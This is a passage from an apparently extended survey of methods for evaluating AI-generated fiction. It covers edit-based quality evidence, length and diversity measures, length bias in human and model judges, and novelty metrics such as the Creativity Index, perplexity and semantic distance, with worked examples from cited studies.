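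Both published reviews were favourable. One, which Mirowski and colleagues quote, said the show "proves that artificial intelligence can in fact write a hit Fringe play". In the other, *Oh no! Bots have invaded theatre and they can do it*, the theatre critic Nicholls (2022) described a play set in a dive bar, with a lounge singer who announces that he is going to sing a special song. Nicholls found the dialogue flat but thought the flatness suited the deadpan performers, and was surprised that the play held together.

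These reviews are weak evidence about the script, because the critics were also responding to the director's edits, the actors' delivery and a second half not written by a machine. Nicholls's remark that the play was coherent is about the script itself and deserves some weight. The laughter is harder to credit to the script, and bad writing may even have helped produce it. In Taproot's *Rapid Fire uses AI for Fringe show but also warns audience* (2025), Joe Vanderhelm, the show's producer, said that the worse the script is, the better the comedy. The company's executive director added that the 2023 scripts were less blatantly bad than the previous year's, and less funny. One of the 2022 performers had also said that a flawless text might not work as well.

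In 2026 the company kept the format but had amateurs write the openings instead of Dramatron. Two seven-year-olds wrote one of them. The three audience reviewers on Edmonton Fringe's *PLAYS BY [BLANKS]* (2026) gave the new show four or five stars. Two of them praised the improvisers. The other praised the amateur writers and thought the actors now had more to work with, so the script may make some difference. Three reviews are too few to settle this, but the show can evidently succeed without a machine's script. A better test would have the same cast perform openings by Dramatron and by human playwrights without telling the audience which was which. Critics could also read the scripts.

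### What heavy editing can mean

A writer may change most of a draft because it is bad, or because it gave them a better idea. Suppose two writers each get a page about the lighthouse keeper, and both end up with a relative distance of 0.6. One spent the time removing clichés. The other noticed a passing mention of the keeper's drowned husband and rebuilt the page around him. The distance is the same in both cases, although the machine's draft helped the second writer far more.

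Writers edit poor drafts more on average. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models and rate each draft from 1 to 10. Drafts rated 2 received an average of 10.2 edits, compared with 2.4 for those rated 10. Across all the paragraphs, though, the correlation between edit distance and the draft's rating was only −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Even this may overstate the relationship, because the writers rated the drafts after editing them, and making many corrections may have lowered their opinion of a draft.

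The amount of editing also depends on the editor. Three of the writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs and averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. Editors' beliefs about who wrote the text matter too. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed keystroke records of people editing the abstracts of computer science papers. The papers' human authors wrote some of the abstracts and a machine wrote the others, and only some editors learned which. Among editors with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract was machine-written cut the share of restructuring edits by 16 percentage points and raised by 19 points the share that only replaced words or phrases.

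Light editing is just as ambiguous. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a survey with 36 responses, an automatic measure of similarity showed that 58% of the chatbot drafts needed minor edits or none and 25% needed major rewriting. The paper presents this as a sign that most writers ended up with satisfactory drafts. But some writers had exchanged as many as 18 messages with the chatbot. If a writer prompts the chatbot to rewrite a paragraph three times and then accepts it, comparing the chatbot's last draft with the final text will show no change.

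The distance between the draft and the final text is also a poor measure of the writer's effort. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research on translation in which correcting a bad machine draft sometimes took more work than translating from scratch.

A writer can also change a lot of words and still keep the machine's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to edit machine-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like their own writing. The 81 participants in the analysis also wrote other texts without help. The researchers measured style with embeddings designed to capture an author's habits rather than the subject. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they were still closer to the machine's. The participants didn't seem to notice, and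 judged the edited texts to be as representative of themselves as the ones they had written alone.

Some people in the study made dense edits and others made scattered ones, and neither approach worked better. The comparison with their unaided writing may somewhat understate their success, because the unaided texts were for different tasks, and a person may write an apology and a wedding speech in different styles.

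### Professional edits as evidence of quality

An edit is more informative if we know why the writer made it and whether it improved the text. In the study of 1,057 paragraphs, the writers gave a reason for each of their 8,035 edits. The seven main reasons were cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Awkward wording was the most common, at 28%.

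These labels help separate faults from other reasons for editing. The writers made fewer corrections for cliché and awkward wording in higher-rated drafts, but they cut exposition and added detail about as often in good drafts as in bad ones. A count of clichés removed may therefore be a better sign of a weak draft than total edit distance, which combines all these kinds of edit.

Writers who agree that a phrase is bad may still label the problem differently and change the phrase by different amounts. Three writers objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One deleted it, one reduced it to numbers that "stared back", and one wrote a new image of numbers racing upwards. Their edit distances for this phrase would differ considerably.

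Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked whether the editing helped. Writers from the project compared three versions of a paragraph. They generally preferred the version edited by a professional to the one edited by a language model, and preferred both to the untouched draft. The distance between a draft and its edited version measures only how much the text changed, so it can't show whether the edits made the paragraph better or worse.

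Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then used the edits to build a measure that can score unedited text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), they trained a model on pairs of paragraphs from before and after professional editing, together with the editors' ratings. To test it, they had nine other professional writers rank different versions of the same passage. The writers agreed with the model's preference 66% of the time overall. When the scores of two versions differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, little better than chance. When the gap was more than three points, agreement rose to 80%. The score is therefore useful mainly for finding large differences.

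The model's median score also rose by 0.2 with each of a professional's edits as the researchers applied them one by one. This is limited evidence of its judgment, because in its training pairs the edited version always counted as the better one. On a wider test of five collections of rated pairs, its average accuracy was 74.3%. It scored 99.8% on the collection that pairs human with machine writing, where a program built only to detect machine text scored 100%. Without that collection, its average falls to about 68%.

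This approach assumes that editing improves a text, which is a safer assumption for bad drafts than for good ones. Da Silva and colleagues found that people editing scientific abstracts improved the weakest passages and made the strongest ones worse, according to computed measures of qualities such as structure and coherence. Some of that is a statistical effect, since almost any rewording tends to move an extreme score towards the middle. The finding also may not apply to stories, because the texts were abstracts and few of the editors were likely to be professional writers.

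Still, the fiction paragraphs in the 2024 study were rated only 4.5 out of 10 on average before editing, which left plenty of room for improvement. Today's models may well write better drafts, but editors who are paid to make changes will probably keep making them. Researchers who want to use such edits as evidence should have people other than the editors compare the two versions without knowing which came first.

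## Word counts and other properties of the text

Researchers can also measure a text without comparing it to a draft or a reference text. The simplest measure is word count, which shows how much a person or a system wrote and whether the text kept to a length limit. For example, all twelve test stories in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) supposedly met a limit of 350 to 450 words, but their published word counts go up to 470.

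Word counts also show which systems follow instructions about length. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked four language models for 500-word stories. The two DeepSeek models tended to write fewer than 400 words, so the researchers added a line telling them to make the story as long as possible.

A word count says nothing about quality, since a writer can double the length of the lighthouse story by describing the sea twice. Some researchers nevertheless put length into a quality score. *CreAgentive* (2025), which presents a system for writing long fiction, uses this formula:

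length score = ½ × [log(1 + words/1000) + min(1, chapters/baseline)]

With natural logarithms, a novel with enough chapters scores 1.70 at 10,000 words and 2.81 at 100,000. This is a reasonable measure of output, because keeping a long story going is part of the task. But the score rises by the same amount even if the extra 90,000 words are dull.

### Variety, readability and syntax

The commonest measure of vocabulary is the ratio of distinct to total words, also called the type-token ratio. N-gram diversity applies the same idea to runs of words:

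distinct ratio = different words / total words

n-gram diversity = different n-grams / total n-grams

"She buried the letter under the pear tree" has eight words, seven of them different, so its distinct ratio is 0.875. Its seven two-word sequences are all different, so its diversity is 1. Repetition scores measure the opposite, such as the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once. A story that keeps repeating "she looked out at the sea" would score high.

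Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read. Flesch reading ease, from the 1940s, uses the average length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher Flesch reading ease scores mean easier text. "The keeper opened the letter. It was blank." scores 86. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so "she buried the pear under the letter tree" scores the same as "she buried the letter under the pear tree". The two sentences also have the same word count, distinct ratio and two-word diversity.

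Readability is more useful for checking whether a text was too hard for its readers. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, the researchers applied a related formula, which gives a US school grade, to twelve stories in different tones. The clinical stories averaged grade 9.0 and the melancholic ones 6.7. Since every story was below grade 10, the researchers concluded that differences in the ratings came from style, not difficulty. That is plausible for comprehension, but readers also found the clinical stories much less moving, and their slightly harder prose may have contributed.

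Other measures describe how sentences are built. A constituency tree divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, then words. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, measured the tree's depth as the average length of its branches. In "The keeper read the letter", the first three words are each two steps below the whole sentence. The last two are three steps down, because "the letter" is a phrase inside the verb phrase. The average depth is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3)/5, or 2.4. Adding "from her husband" raises it to 3.5. A deeper tree means a more complicated sentence, which may be elegant or just hard to follow.

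Repetition can also occur in grammar when the words are all different. "The old keeper read the letter" and "A young sailor lost a boat" have no word in common, but both run determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, noun. To detect this, a program replaces each word with its part of speech and compresses the result, much as a computer shrinks a file into a zip archive:

compression ratio = size of the tag sequence / size after compression

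Compression stores repeated patterns only once, so a higher compression ratio means more repetitive syntax. If 2,000 bytes of part-of-speech tags shrink to 400, the ratio is 5. Two other measures use templates, which are sequences of tags that recur at least a set number of times. The template rate is the share of the text's words that belong to at least one template. Templates-per-token is the average number of template instances each word belongs to, so overlapping templates raise the score.

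Such measures have had little success in predicting what readers think of a story, though the repetition count that tracked coherence in HANNA is a partial exception. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared seven automatic measures, most of them of this kind, with human ratings of 200 stories. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, and the highest positive one, 0.29, was between repetitive syntax and rated elaboration. The ratings were noisy, with only about two per story, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger.

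### Why longer texts look less varied

The distinct ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the", "she" and "and" recur, as do the names of characters and places. For example, a 100-word text with 70 different words has a ratio of 0.70, while a 1,000-word text with 400 has a ratio of 0.40, although the longer text may draw on just as rich a vocabulary.

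Compression ratios also depend on text length, because a longer text gives the program more earlier material to match and makes the compressed file's fixed overhead count for less. Templates-per-token divides by length, but a pattern has more chances to reach the required number of repeats in a long text, so dividing alone doesn't remove the effect.

Selecting texts for variety can favor short ones. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) examined a training method that teaches a model to prefer the more diverse of two stories, each about five sentences long. When the researchers chose pairs for diversity without controlling for length, the preferred story was on average 50 words shorter than the other, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to write shorter stories.

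Text length can also distort comparisons of diversity between prompts. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), adding a length limit to the prompt substantially raised the measured diversity of the models' output. The paper attributes this to a drop in self-repetition, but shorter texts tend to repeat less anyway.

*Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* (Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) scores a story by the average distance in meaning between all its words. A story that connects a grandmother, a digital letter and an alien war scores higher than one about posting a letter to a grandmother. Deshpande and colleagues point out that this measure favours longer texts.

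### Adjusting for expected repetition

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinctness. It divides the number of different words, N, by the number we would expect if someone drew C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words, where C is the length of the text:

E[N] = V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C)

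adjusted score = N / E[N]

The chance that one draw misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V, so the chance that all C draws miss it is that fraction raised to the power C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying that chance by V gives the expected number of different words.

| | 100-word text | 1,000-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 70 | 400 |
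| Plain ratio | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Expected different words, V = 10,000 | 99.5 | 951.7 |
| Adjusted score, V = 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted score, V = 128,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The correction barely narrows the gap. A thousand random draws from 10,000 words rarely repeat a word, so the expected number of different words is close to 1,000 and the adjusted score is close to the plain ratio. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, as in Meta's Llama 3 models, the correction practically disappears. The formula treats "the" and "lighthouse" as equally likely, but in real writing a few very common words account for most repetition.

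Liu and colleagues designed the measure for large pools of text and tested it on thousands of short replies from each of ten dialogue systems. The adjusted scores were roughly two to three times the plain ones. On one dataset, two systems had the same plain score, 2.35, but the one with longer replies had the higher adjusted score, 5.23 against 4.80, and human raters also judged its replies more diverse. Across the ten systems, the adjustment raised the correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on the other. On Twitter posts, the adjusted score still fell with length. Liu and colleagues suggest that the site's length limit led people to pack more into fewer words.

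They also advise that the exact vocabulary size, V, hardly matters above about 30,000. This is true for a single story, where the correction is negligible anyway, but in a pool of 54,000 words, raising V from 30,522 to 128,000 would lower the score by about 43%. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same V. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) takes V from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so models with different tokenizers could get different scores for identical text.

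*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* applies the measure to single stories and describes it as independent of length. Its machine-written stories could be at most 500 words long. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number of different words in a 500-word story is 496, so the correction for length is less than 1%.

The moving-average ratio is one of the measures better suited to short texts. It is the share of distinct words in a window of, say, 50 words, averaged as the window moves through the text one word at a time. All the windows are the same size, so a long story doesn't score lower just because it is long. But the measure misses repetition farther apart than the window, such as a paragraph that comes back 300 words later.

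Deshpande and colleagues instead rank each story against others of the same length. They collected 800,000 short stories from two small models, grouped them by word count and divided each group into tenths by diversity. A new 90-word story in the top tenth is more diverse than at least 90% of the 90-word stories in the collection. The ranking works with any diversity measure but depends on which stories are in the collection.

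### Do readers prefer longer stories?

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from human-written stories on a Reddit forum, pairing stories written from the same prompt in which one had more upvotes than the other. The story with more upvotes was longer in 65.25% of the pairs, so a program that only counted words would have picked it that often.

Length had a much weaker effect in a controlled rating study, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). People, GPT-4 Turbo or a mixture of the two planned, wrote and revised short stories in stages, and four online readers without special expertise rated each of the 427 versions. The rank correlation between rated creativity and word count was 0.178, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The researchers had told the model to write 100 to 200 words at most stages, in line with the human contributions, and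 a wider range of lengths might have produced a larger effect.

The relationship between length and human ratings was stronger for very short answers. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports on people who thought of unusual uses for a box or a rope. Human creativity ratings rose with the number of words in an answer (a correlation of 0.41), while an automatic score based on distance in meaning fell (−0.25). According to the paper, these opposite effects seem to explain why the automatic score was negatively related to the human ratings overall.

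Correlations pooled across systems can be misleading when the systems write at different lengths. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one from an ordinary model in the same family.

| Reasoning model and its rival | Average difference in length | Preference for the reasoning model |
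|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 95 words longer | 42.9% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 41 words shorter | 60.0% and 62.9% (two settings) |

Across all 60 pairs, extra length correlated negatively with readers' preference (−0.34), but within each family the correlation was weakly positive (0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for GPT) and not statistically significant. The pooled figure alone is misleading because it combines one family whose stories were longer and did worse with another whose stories were shorter and did better.

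Language-model judges often favour length too. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures how far such judges favour their own model's output, longer texts received higher ratings on every dimension. Training can also produce this bias. When Fein and colleagues trained a small model on story pairs without balancing their lengths, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

Length and scores aren't always correlated in the same direction. In the study of reasoning models, the language-model judge tended to give longer stories lower scores for authenticity, emotional effect and engagement. This could again be a difference between model families. The judge scored GPT-5's shorter stories about half a point higher on a five-point scale and DeepSeek-R1's longer ones only a fifth of a point higher, which would produce a negative correlation even if length had no influence. The stories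 were also all meant to be 400 to 600 words long, so the study provides little evidence of how the judge would compare a 300-word story with a 3,000-word one.

### Fixed lengths, matched pairs and regression

The most direct remedy is to set the same length for every writer. In the comparison of reasoning models, each model had up to ten attempts to write between 400 and 600 words, and the attempt closest to 500 was kept. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's stories averaged 585 words and DeepSeek-V3's 490. The extra line that made the DeepSeek models write more also asked for "rich details and depth", which may have changed their style as well as their length. Both DeepSeek models received it, so the comparison between them was still fair.

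A limit on sentences allows more variation in length than a limit on words. Ismayilzada and colleagues asked people and models for stories of at most five sentences and discarded any with fewer than three or more than seven. A five-sentence story can contain 40 words or 150, and word count helped predict general readers' ratings.

Researchers can also cut finished texts to a common length. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) cut stories to 150 words before measuring variety. This works for counting words, but readers couldn't fairly judge a story without its ending. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead controlled length during training, with a penalty that kept the model's average output length close to its earlier level. According to the paper, scores from language-model judges can't reliably be corrected for length afterwards.

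A second remedy is to match lengths, either within each pair or across the whole set. Deshpande and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. This condition and three others on quality and diversity left slightly more than 3,000 of 200,000 pairs. Fein and colleagues allowed unequal lengths within a pair but removed pairs until the winner was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. A judge that always picks the longer story is then right only half the time. This second method keeps more of the data and a natural range of lengths, but length can still affect the judgment of any single pair.

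The third remedy is to include length as a covariate, an extra factor in a regression:

rating = a + b × (1 if machine-written, 0 if human) + c × word count

Suppose machine stories are on average 100 words longer than human ones and score 0.5 points higher. If each extra 100 words is associated with a 0.2-point higher score among stories of the same origin, the estimated difference between machine and human stories of equal length, b, is 0.3 points.

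It matters how researchers estimate c. Li, Hu and colleagues fitted a relationship between creativity and word count across all their stories, then analysed how far each rating was above or below the prediction. If the better-liked groups also wrote longer stories, this would remove part of the real difference between groups along with the effect of length. Estimating the group and length effects in one regression avoids this problem. *Play Favorites* added length as a covariate to test whether a preference for long answers explained why some language-model judges rated their own model's output too highly. The bias stayed almost the same, so such a preference can't explain much of it.

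Regression also needs stories of similar length in every group being compared. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures how hard it is to forecast what happens next in a story, and compares fiction from *The New Yorker* with stories from other collections and from language models. It uses a regression and also sorts the stories into four length ranges. When predictability was averaged over each story, *The New Yorker* was the least predictable source in the three longest ranges. The shortest range had only six *New Yorker* stories, because the magazine seldom prints fiction under about 1,000 words. A regression would still give an estimate for that range, but the estimate would rest mostly on longer stories and an assumption that the trend continues.

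### Padding or real elaboration

All three remedies treat length as separate from quality, which is right when the extra words are padding. If a judge prefers a lighthouse story because it describes the dark sea three times, controlling for length removes a bias. But the extra words might instead show the keeper recognising her husband's handwriting and hiding the letter from the supply boat. These details help make the story better, but a regression deducts as much for them as for padding.

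The risk is greatest when the rating is supposed to reflect detail. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) introduces an automatic judge for creative problem-solving. It reports that the judge's "Development" scores depend less on length than those of a simpler method, and presents this as evidence of reduced bias. Development means how detailed an action plan is, and a detailed plan usually needs more words. A lower correlation could mean that padding affects the scores less, or that the judge misses some of the detail. Only a comparison with human ratings of the same plans can show which.

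Reversing which text is longer doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which isn't about creative writing, began with pairs in which the better text was nearly always longer. The researchers then rewrote the weaker texts to be longer than the better ones and had the same people judge again. After balancing for length, only about a third of the better texts' original advantage remained. The researchers warn that the drop doesn't measure bias alone, since longer texts may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text to a target length can change its quality.

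Elaboration also matters more to some kinds of writing than to others. In *CLIN* (2026), people rated 200 short Persian literary texts. Their creativity ratings correlated at 0.58 with originality but only 0.25 with elaboration, so controlling for length would probably remove little of what those readers meant by creativity. In HANNA, rated complexity rose with length, so the same adjustment could remove much of what that rating was meant to capture.

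Whether to control for length also depends on the research question. A magazine editor with a 1,000-word limit needs to know which system writes better at that length, so a fixed length is appropriate. In a study of whether a tool helps novices develop their ideas, controlling for length would remove part of the benefit being measured, so the researchers should report the results with and without the adjustment.

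A more direct test would have a writer expand one short story into two longer versions of equal length, one that restates what is already there and one that develops the scene. If judges rate the padded version above the original, they are rewarding length itself. If they raise their ratings only for the developed version, they are responding to the new material, and a statistical correction for length would wrongly lower that version's score.

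## Novelty measured against existing text

Measures of novelty give a text a higher score the less it resembles other writing. The arithmetic is similar to that used for scoring a story against a reference text, where a close match raises the score. Novelty measures also compare the text with a whole collection rather than one human story. The collection may be a few dozen answers to the same prompt or a large part of the web.

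### The Creativity Index

Language models learn from human writing, so a striking phrase in a machine's story may really be someone else's. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed the Creativity Index to measure how much of a text someone could piece together from phrases already on the web. A program looks for the text's n-grams in a corpus, a large searchable collection of documents. For a minimum length L, it calculates the share of words that lie outside every matching run of L or more words. It then adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

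uniqueness(L) = words outside every matching run of L or more words / total words

Creativity Index = uniqueness(5) + uniqueness(6) + … up to a chosen maximum

Take the 16-word sentence "At the end of the day she buried his letter in the middle of the garden." Suppose the only runs of five or more words it shares with the corpus are "at the end of the day she", "in the middle of the garden" and parts of those two.

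| Minimum length L | Words in a matching run | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a minimum match length of five words, only "buried his letter" is unique. The index over these four lengths is 1.94. Some researchers instead report the average, which is 0.48 here and always falls between 0 and 1. A sentence with no matching runs would average 1. "She buried the pear under the letter tree" probably would, since few people can have written any five consecutive words of it.

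The search program, DJ Search, needs at most two lookups per word, or 800 for a 400-word story, whereas looking up every run separately would take about 80,000. If "at the end of the day she" occurs in the corpus, "the end of the day she" must occur too, so the program can skip that check and test the shorter run with the next word added. It can also count close paraphrases as matches by comparing word embeddings.

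The corpus was RedPajama, with 900 million web documents. Professional authors and well-known speakers scored 66% higher on average than the models, which included GPT-3 and ChatGPT. These models are now very old. Training the models on human preferences, the step that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, lowered their index by 30% when only exact matches counted and by 9% when paraphrases counted too. The training seems to have made their wording more conventional while changing the content less.

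### How the corpus and settings change the score

Adding documents to the corpus can only create matches, so a text's novelty score either falls or stays the same. A text already in the corpus scores zero. Lu, Sclar and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied or quoted the human works they were testing.

A corpus can also be too old. RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's training data does, so a recent phrase that GPT-4 had picked up would look original. To avoid this problem, the researchers had three other language models continue 150,000 sentences and used the results as the corpus. Human novelists then scored 30% higher than GPT-4. But a model's writing is likely to share more with other models' writing than a novelist's does, so this result shows that GPT-4 writes like other models, not that it borrows more from people.

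The age of a text may also affect the scores of human writing. Classic literature scored 22% higher than popular young adult fiction, and Lu, Sclar and colleagues suggest that the classics have richer themes, techniques and language. A web corpus probably also contains far more present-day than nineteenth-century prose, so some old phrases may count as original because they have gone out of use.

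*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 150 human-written and 150 machine-written story plots using two corpora and several ranges of length. The table gives average uniqueness.

| Corpus | Lengths counted | Human plots | Machine plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the Pile | 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Sample of the Pile | 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Sample of Dolma | 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 |
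| Sample of Dolma | 5 to 11 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The human plots scored higher every time, but the average machine plot measured against the Pile scored almost the same as the average human plot measured against Dolma (0.47 and 0.48), so scores from two studies can be compared only if the corpus and settings are the same. Counting longer runs also shrinks the gap between human and machine scores, because few runs of ten or eleven words appear in other text, whoever wrote them. In the garden example, extending the range from 5–8 words to 5–12 raises the clichéd sentence's average from 0.48 to 0.74.

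The test treated every human plot as creative and every machine plot as uncreative, so it shows that the index can distinguish human plots from machine ones, which isn't quite the same as recognising creativity. An ingenious idea can be expressed in ordinary words, and on practical problems that called for using everyday objects in unexpected ways, unconventional solutions scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings of a story's creativity.

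### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. If three successive words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and its cube root is 0.1. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 10, which means that the words were on average as hard to predict as a pick from ten equally likely ones. For N words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

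The probabilities can come from counts in a corpus. To score "tree" in "she buried the letter under the pear tree", a program finds the longest run of words just before "tree" that occurs in the corpus. If that run is "under the pear", and 30 of its 40 occurrences continue with "tree", the probability is 0.75. This method needs a corpus large enough to contain most ordinary phrases. Finding out what a model has added to its training data requires that data, which few companies publish.

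A language model can supply the probabilities instead, without a corpus search. The result still depends on the model's training data, and also on how well the model was trained. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, preferred direct counts because a model may have learned some parts of its data better than others. Their measure is the share of a text's four-word sequences that never occur in the Pile, which is simpler than either kind of perplexity.

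The choice of model can matter a good deal, and a more capable model does not always give a better measure of novelty. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, compared the improbability of about 15,000 metaphorical words with people's ratings of how novel the metaphors were. The rank correlation was 0.42 with probabilities from the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.29 with those from the much larger Llama-8B. Larger models did better, however, on two sets of specially constructed sentences.

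One of their examples, "The arrested water shone and danced", shows a further problem. A model that reads from left to right gives "arrested" a probability of about 1 in 1,000, based only on "The". It hasn't yet processed "water", which makes "arrested" a metaphor. When the researchers first gave the model the whole sentence with a blank in place of "arrested", the probability fell to about 1 in a million. This method raised the correlations with human ratings by a few points.

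Improbable words may also just be badly chosen. In the comparison by Lu, Liu and colleagues, human plots had an average perplexity of 7.0 and machine plots 7.4, but scores varied so much within each group that they didn't help separate the two. Readers in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* gave stories with higher perplexity slightly lower ratings on almost every quality, including effectiveness (a correlation of −0.23).

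### Distance in meaning

Counting n-grams can give a high novelty score to an old idea in new words. Semantic distance is meant to avoid this by comparing the texts' embeddings. It is usually one minus their cosine similarity, so two texts with nearly the same meaning have a distance close to zero. Researchers can measure the distance between a story and a comparison set of other stories, or between the ideas within one story.

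Divergent semantic integration, the average distance between all the words in a story, is of the second kind. It needs no other stories, but it depends on the embedding model's training text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "letter" and "lighthouse" might be closer together in a model trained on sea stories than in one trained on news. Johnson and colleagues tried six embedding models on more than 3,500 short narratives by people. The best, BERT, accounted for up to 72% of the variation in human creativity ratings. Some of that may be due to length, since the measure favours longer texts.

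This success hasn't carried over reliably to comparisons of human and machine writing. Lu, Liu and colleagues had a language model pick out the five main concepts in each text and averaged the distances between them. Human plots scored 0.45 and machine plots 0.42, while rejected research papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones. Each group had 30 texts, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Ismayilzada and colleagues did find that semantic diversity helped predict expert ratings of very short stories.

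A story about a grandmother, a tax return and a volcano includes very different subjects whether or not the writer connects them. None of these measures can distinguish a bold connection from an arbitrary one, so researchers need people to judge whether the unusual wording is effective.

### What professional writers made of novel phrases

Saakyan and colleagues hired 26 professional writers to do this, phrase by phrase. The passages, about 400 words each, came from 50 pieces of fiction in *The New Yorker*. Two language models, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 more passages from summaries of the human ones. The researchers chose these models because their training data are public, so they could calculate perplexity against the text each model was trained on (2.6 trillion tokens for OLMo and 4.2 trillion for OLMo-2).

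Each writer got batches of ten passages, half of them written by people, and three writers worked on each batch. A program had split the passages into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them. For each highlighted expression, the writers said whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The writers could also mark creative expressions that the program had not highlighted, and they added 241. Including a later batch from newer models, the study collected 8,618 annotations of 2,783 highlighted expressions.

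The odds that an expression counted as creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty, measured here by perplexity. Yet about 91% of the judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions were "not creative", and 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter were not called creative by any writer.

Both results hold because creative expressions are rare. The study's regression gives these estimates for human-written expressions, for a typical writer and passage:

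| N-gram novelty | Creative expressions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Average | 36 |
| One standard deviation above average | 68 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 125 |

Even two standard deviations above average, seven expressions in eight are not creative.

The 91% also makes the measure look worse than it is. The published counts suggest that about 5% of all the judgments in this analysis were "creative". At that rate, the top quarter for novelty would be about 95% uncreative if the ranking were random, and still 80% uncreative if it were perfect, because only 5 of every 25 expressions in it could be creative. At 91%, n-gram novelty is better than chance but well short of perfect.

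Two features of the design affect these figures. The program chose which expressions to highlight partly by their n-gram novelty, so the writers were asked about fewer ordinary phrases. When one writer marked an extra expression as creative, the analysis assumed that writers who hadn't marked it found it uncreative, although some might have agreed if asked. This assumption probably makes creative expressions look a little rarer than they were.

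The measure also missed good writing. A quarter of the distinct creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One writer praised a description of a fallen pine bough "like the severed hand of a giant". People have written about giants and severed hands before, so the wording scores low. A count of word sequences can't detect that applying the image to a branch on a roof is new.

### Does unusual wording fit the passage?

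Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether novel expressions fitted their context less well, excluding those that made no sense on their own. In human writing, novelty had no measurable effect on fit. With each standard deviation of added novelty, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 16% in OLMo's text and about 38% in OLMo-2's. One writer thought OLMo-2's description of spoken words as threads in "the slow weaving of trust" was a mixed metaphor.

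These are changes in odds, and most expressions fitted. According to the regression, the share of OLMo-2 expressions that a typical writer would find out of place rises from about 1.3% at average novelty to 2.0% one standard deviation higher. For OLMo it rises from 8.1% to 9.4%, and for human text it stays at 1.9%. The evidence that novelty affects fit differently than in human text is much stronger for OLMo-2 than for OLMo, where the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps people usually have a reason for writing an odd phrase, whereas these models sometimes just produced an unlikely word, but the study didn't test this.

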